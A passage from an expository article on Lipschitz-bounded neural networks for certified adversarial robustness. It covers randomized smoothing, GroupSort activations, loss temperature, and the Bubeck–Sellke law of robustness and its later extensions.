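At the smaller radius, the best Lipschitz network is 19 points less accurate on clean images than an ordinary network. An unconstrained network can also be certified, but only at tiny radii. With a bound of 52,500 on L̂, as for the ResNet18 above, a lead of 10 certifies a radius of about 0.00013, roughly a thousandth of 36/255.

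Randomized smoothing can certify any network, including an unconstrained one. It adds random noise to the input many times and returns the class the network predicts most often. This creates a new classifier whose certified radius grows with the size of the majority. But Hu and colleagues point out that each image takes thousands of runs or more, and that the certificate has a small probability of being wrong.

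### Is the architecture or the training to blame?

One explanation for the lost accuracy is that constrained layers can't represent the necessary functions. The absolute value |x| has a Lipschitz constant of 1, and a ReLU network can compute it as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). But the two linear layers in this formula each have norm √2, so scaling each down to norm 1 changes the output to ½|x|.

In *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation*, Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2018) trace the problem to layers that shrink the slope. The output can keep a slope of 1 or −1 only if no layer shrinks it. ReLU can shrink it because it removes the contribution of every coordinate that it sets to zero. Anil and colleagues replace ReLU with GroupSort, which sorts coordinates in small groups without discarding any. With GroupSort, a network can compute |x| using layers that each have a Lipschitz constant of 1. The first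 layer turns x into the pair (x/√2, −x/√2), which has the same length as x. Sorting gives (|x|/√2, −|x|/√2), and the last layer subtracts the second number from the first and divides by √2 to get |x|.

GroupSort networks with suitable limits on their layers can provably come arbitrarily close to any Lipschitz function. Brau and colleagues caution that the proof uses the largest coordinate difference as its measure of distance, so it doesn't carry over directly to the Euclidean certificate. *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* (2025) proves that ReLU networks with residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, can also approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with a single output. Brau and colleagues know of no such result for several outputs, which a classifier with many classes needs.

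Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021) argue in *Pay attention to your loss* that a Lipschitz bound does not limit which decision boundaries a classifier can represent. Dividing every score of an unconstrained network by the network's Lipschitz constant gives a 1-Lipschitz function that predicts the same classes. To confirm that 1-Lipschitz networks can fit complicated boundaries, they trained one to 99.96% accuracy on CIFAR-100 images with random labels.

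Béthune and colleagues attribute part of the drop in accuracy to the training loss. The standard loss for two classes turns the score into a probability and penalises low probability for the correct class. A 1-Lipschitz network often has small scores. A correct score of 0.1 becomes a probability of only 52%, so training keeps adjusting the network to raise it, possibly at the expense of harder images. Multiplying scores by 100 inside the loss turns 0.1 into a probability above 99.99%, and training can then concentrate on the mistakes. By adjusting this multiplier, called the temperature, they reached 88.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a small network.

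Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026) found in *LiST* that a network trained with a Lipschitz limit of 1 was much less accurate than one with a limit of 32. Under the same loss, raising the limit to 32 has the same effect as multiplying a 1-Lipschitz network's scores by 32. Their method adjusts the limit after each pass through the data until the network's predicted probabilities match how often it is right. Four runs with different starting limits converged to the same value.

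Rescaling a network preserves its accuracy but doesn't change its certified radii, because it divides the lead and the Lipschitz constant by the same number. Béthune and colleagues' argument therefore shows that accurate 1-Lipschitz classifiers exist, but not that any of them have useful certified radii.

The ImageNet results support their view that the training objective largely determines clean accuracy. LipNeXt has the same architecture and Lipschitz constant in both rows, but training for radius 1 instead of 36/255 lowered its clean accuracy from 57% to 41%. The limits that Anil and colleagues identified matter more for certificates than for clean accuracy. With its threshold halved, the network that computes ½|x| separates large inputs from small ones as well as |x| does, but it certifies only half the radius.

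Béthune and colleagues acknowledge that rescaling doesn't help in regression, where the outputs themselves matter. If the ground truth has a slope of 5, no network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 can match it. The engineer has to allow L̂ to be at least 5, which again requires some idea of how steep the ground truth is.

### The law of robustness

Lipschitz-bounded networks also benefit from being larger. When Hu and colleagues made LipNeXt four times as wide, its certified accuracy at radius 1 on a 400-class version of ImageNet rose from 22.9% to 30.0%. A theorem in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (Bubeck and Sellke, 2021) suggests one reason. A model needs about n parameters to fit n data points, but it needs about n·d to fit noisy points smoothly in d dimensions. For 60,000 images of 784 pixels each, n·d is about 47 million.

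The theorem concerns n independent examples and a family of functions with p parameters. Let σ² be the average variance of the output at a given input. If a function in the family has a mean squared error on the examples below σ² by some margin ε, then with high probability its Lipschitz constant is at least of order

(ε/σ)·√(n·d/p),

apart from logarithmic factors. With p = n = 60,000 and d = 784, the square root is 28. With p = n·d, it is 1.

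The theorem makes three further assumptions:

- The outputs are noisy, so σ² is positive. Without noise, the family might contain a smooth function that fits perfectly, however few parameters it has.
- Small changes in the parameters cause only limited changes in the function, and the parameters are not enormous.
- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, or come from a mixture of distributions that do. This means that any Lipschitz function takes nearly the same value at most inputs, as it does for Gaussian inputs with many coordinates.

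The proof is easiest to follow when the labels are random, +1 or −1, and the function must match them exactly. By isoperimetry, a function with constant L cannot take both values often, and one of them has probability at most about exp(−d/L²). If each label occurs in a fair share of the n examples, the chance that a given function fits them all is at most about exp(−n·d/L²). A family with p parameters behaves roughly like a collection of exp(p) functions, so some member is likely to fit only if p is at least about n·d/L². This means L must be at least about √(n·d/p).

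A simple construction can fit n examples smoothly with n·(d + 1) parameters, where d is the input dimension. It stores every input with its output and places a smooth bump of the right height at each input. In high dimensions, random points on a sphere of radius 1 are nearly always more than 1 apart, so the bumps can be wide, with gentle slopes. But new random inputs are also nearly always more than 1 away from the stored ones, so the function is zero there and doesn't predict their outputs.

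For real digits, 47 million parameters is a poor prediction. Madry and colleagues trained networks on MNIST to resist attacks, and accuracy under attack jumped from about 10% to about 90% at roughly 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at 3 million. Bubeck and Sellke suggest replacing 784 with an effective dimension of 15 to 150, since images of digits fill only a small part of the space of all images. The prediction then becomes about 1 to 10 million parameters. They call the comparison "highly speculative", partly because the experiments measured accuracy under attack instead of a Lipschitz constant. By similar reasoning, they estimate that ImageNet needs 10 to 100 billion parameters, at least five times as many as the largest LipNeXt has.

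Bubeck and Sellke show that training a small network to imitate a large one does not avoid the law of robustness unless the large network is exponentially large. Stopping training before the network fits the noise can avoid the law, because the theorem applies only to functions whose training error is below the noise level.

Later papers weaken the assumptions. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) removes the condition on the inputs in one theorem and the condition on the parameters in another. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) covers networks with several outputs and examples that depend on one another, as successive measurements of a machine do. It also gives explicit constants for the original setting. The lower bound on the Lipschitz constant is

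(ε/512)·√(n·d/(c·Q)),

where c describes how strongly the inputs satisfy isoperimetry and Q is p times a logarithmic factor, plus a small term. Even with ε = 1 and c = 1, and with the logarithmic factor set to 1, this bound exceeds 1 for the 60,000 images only if the network has fewer than about 180 parameters. The theorem therefore supports n·d as a rule for how the required size grows, but it doesn't prove that a smooth fit to these images takes 47 million parameters.
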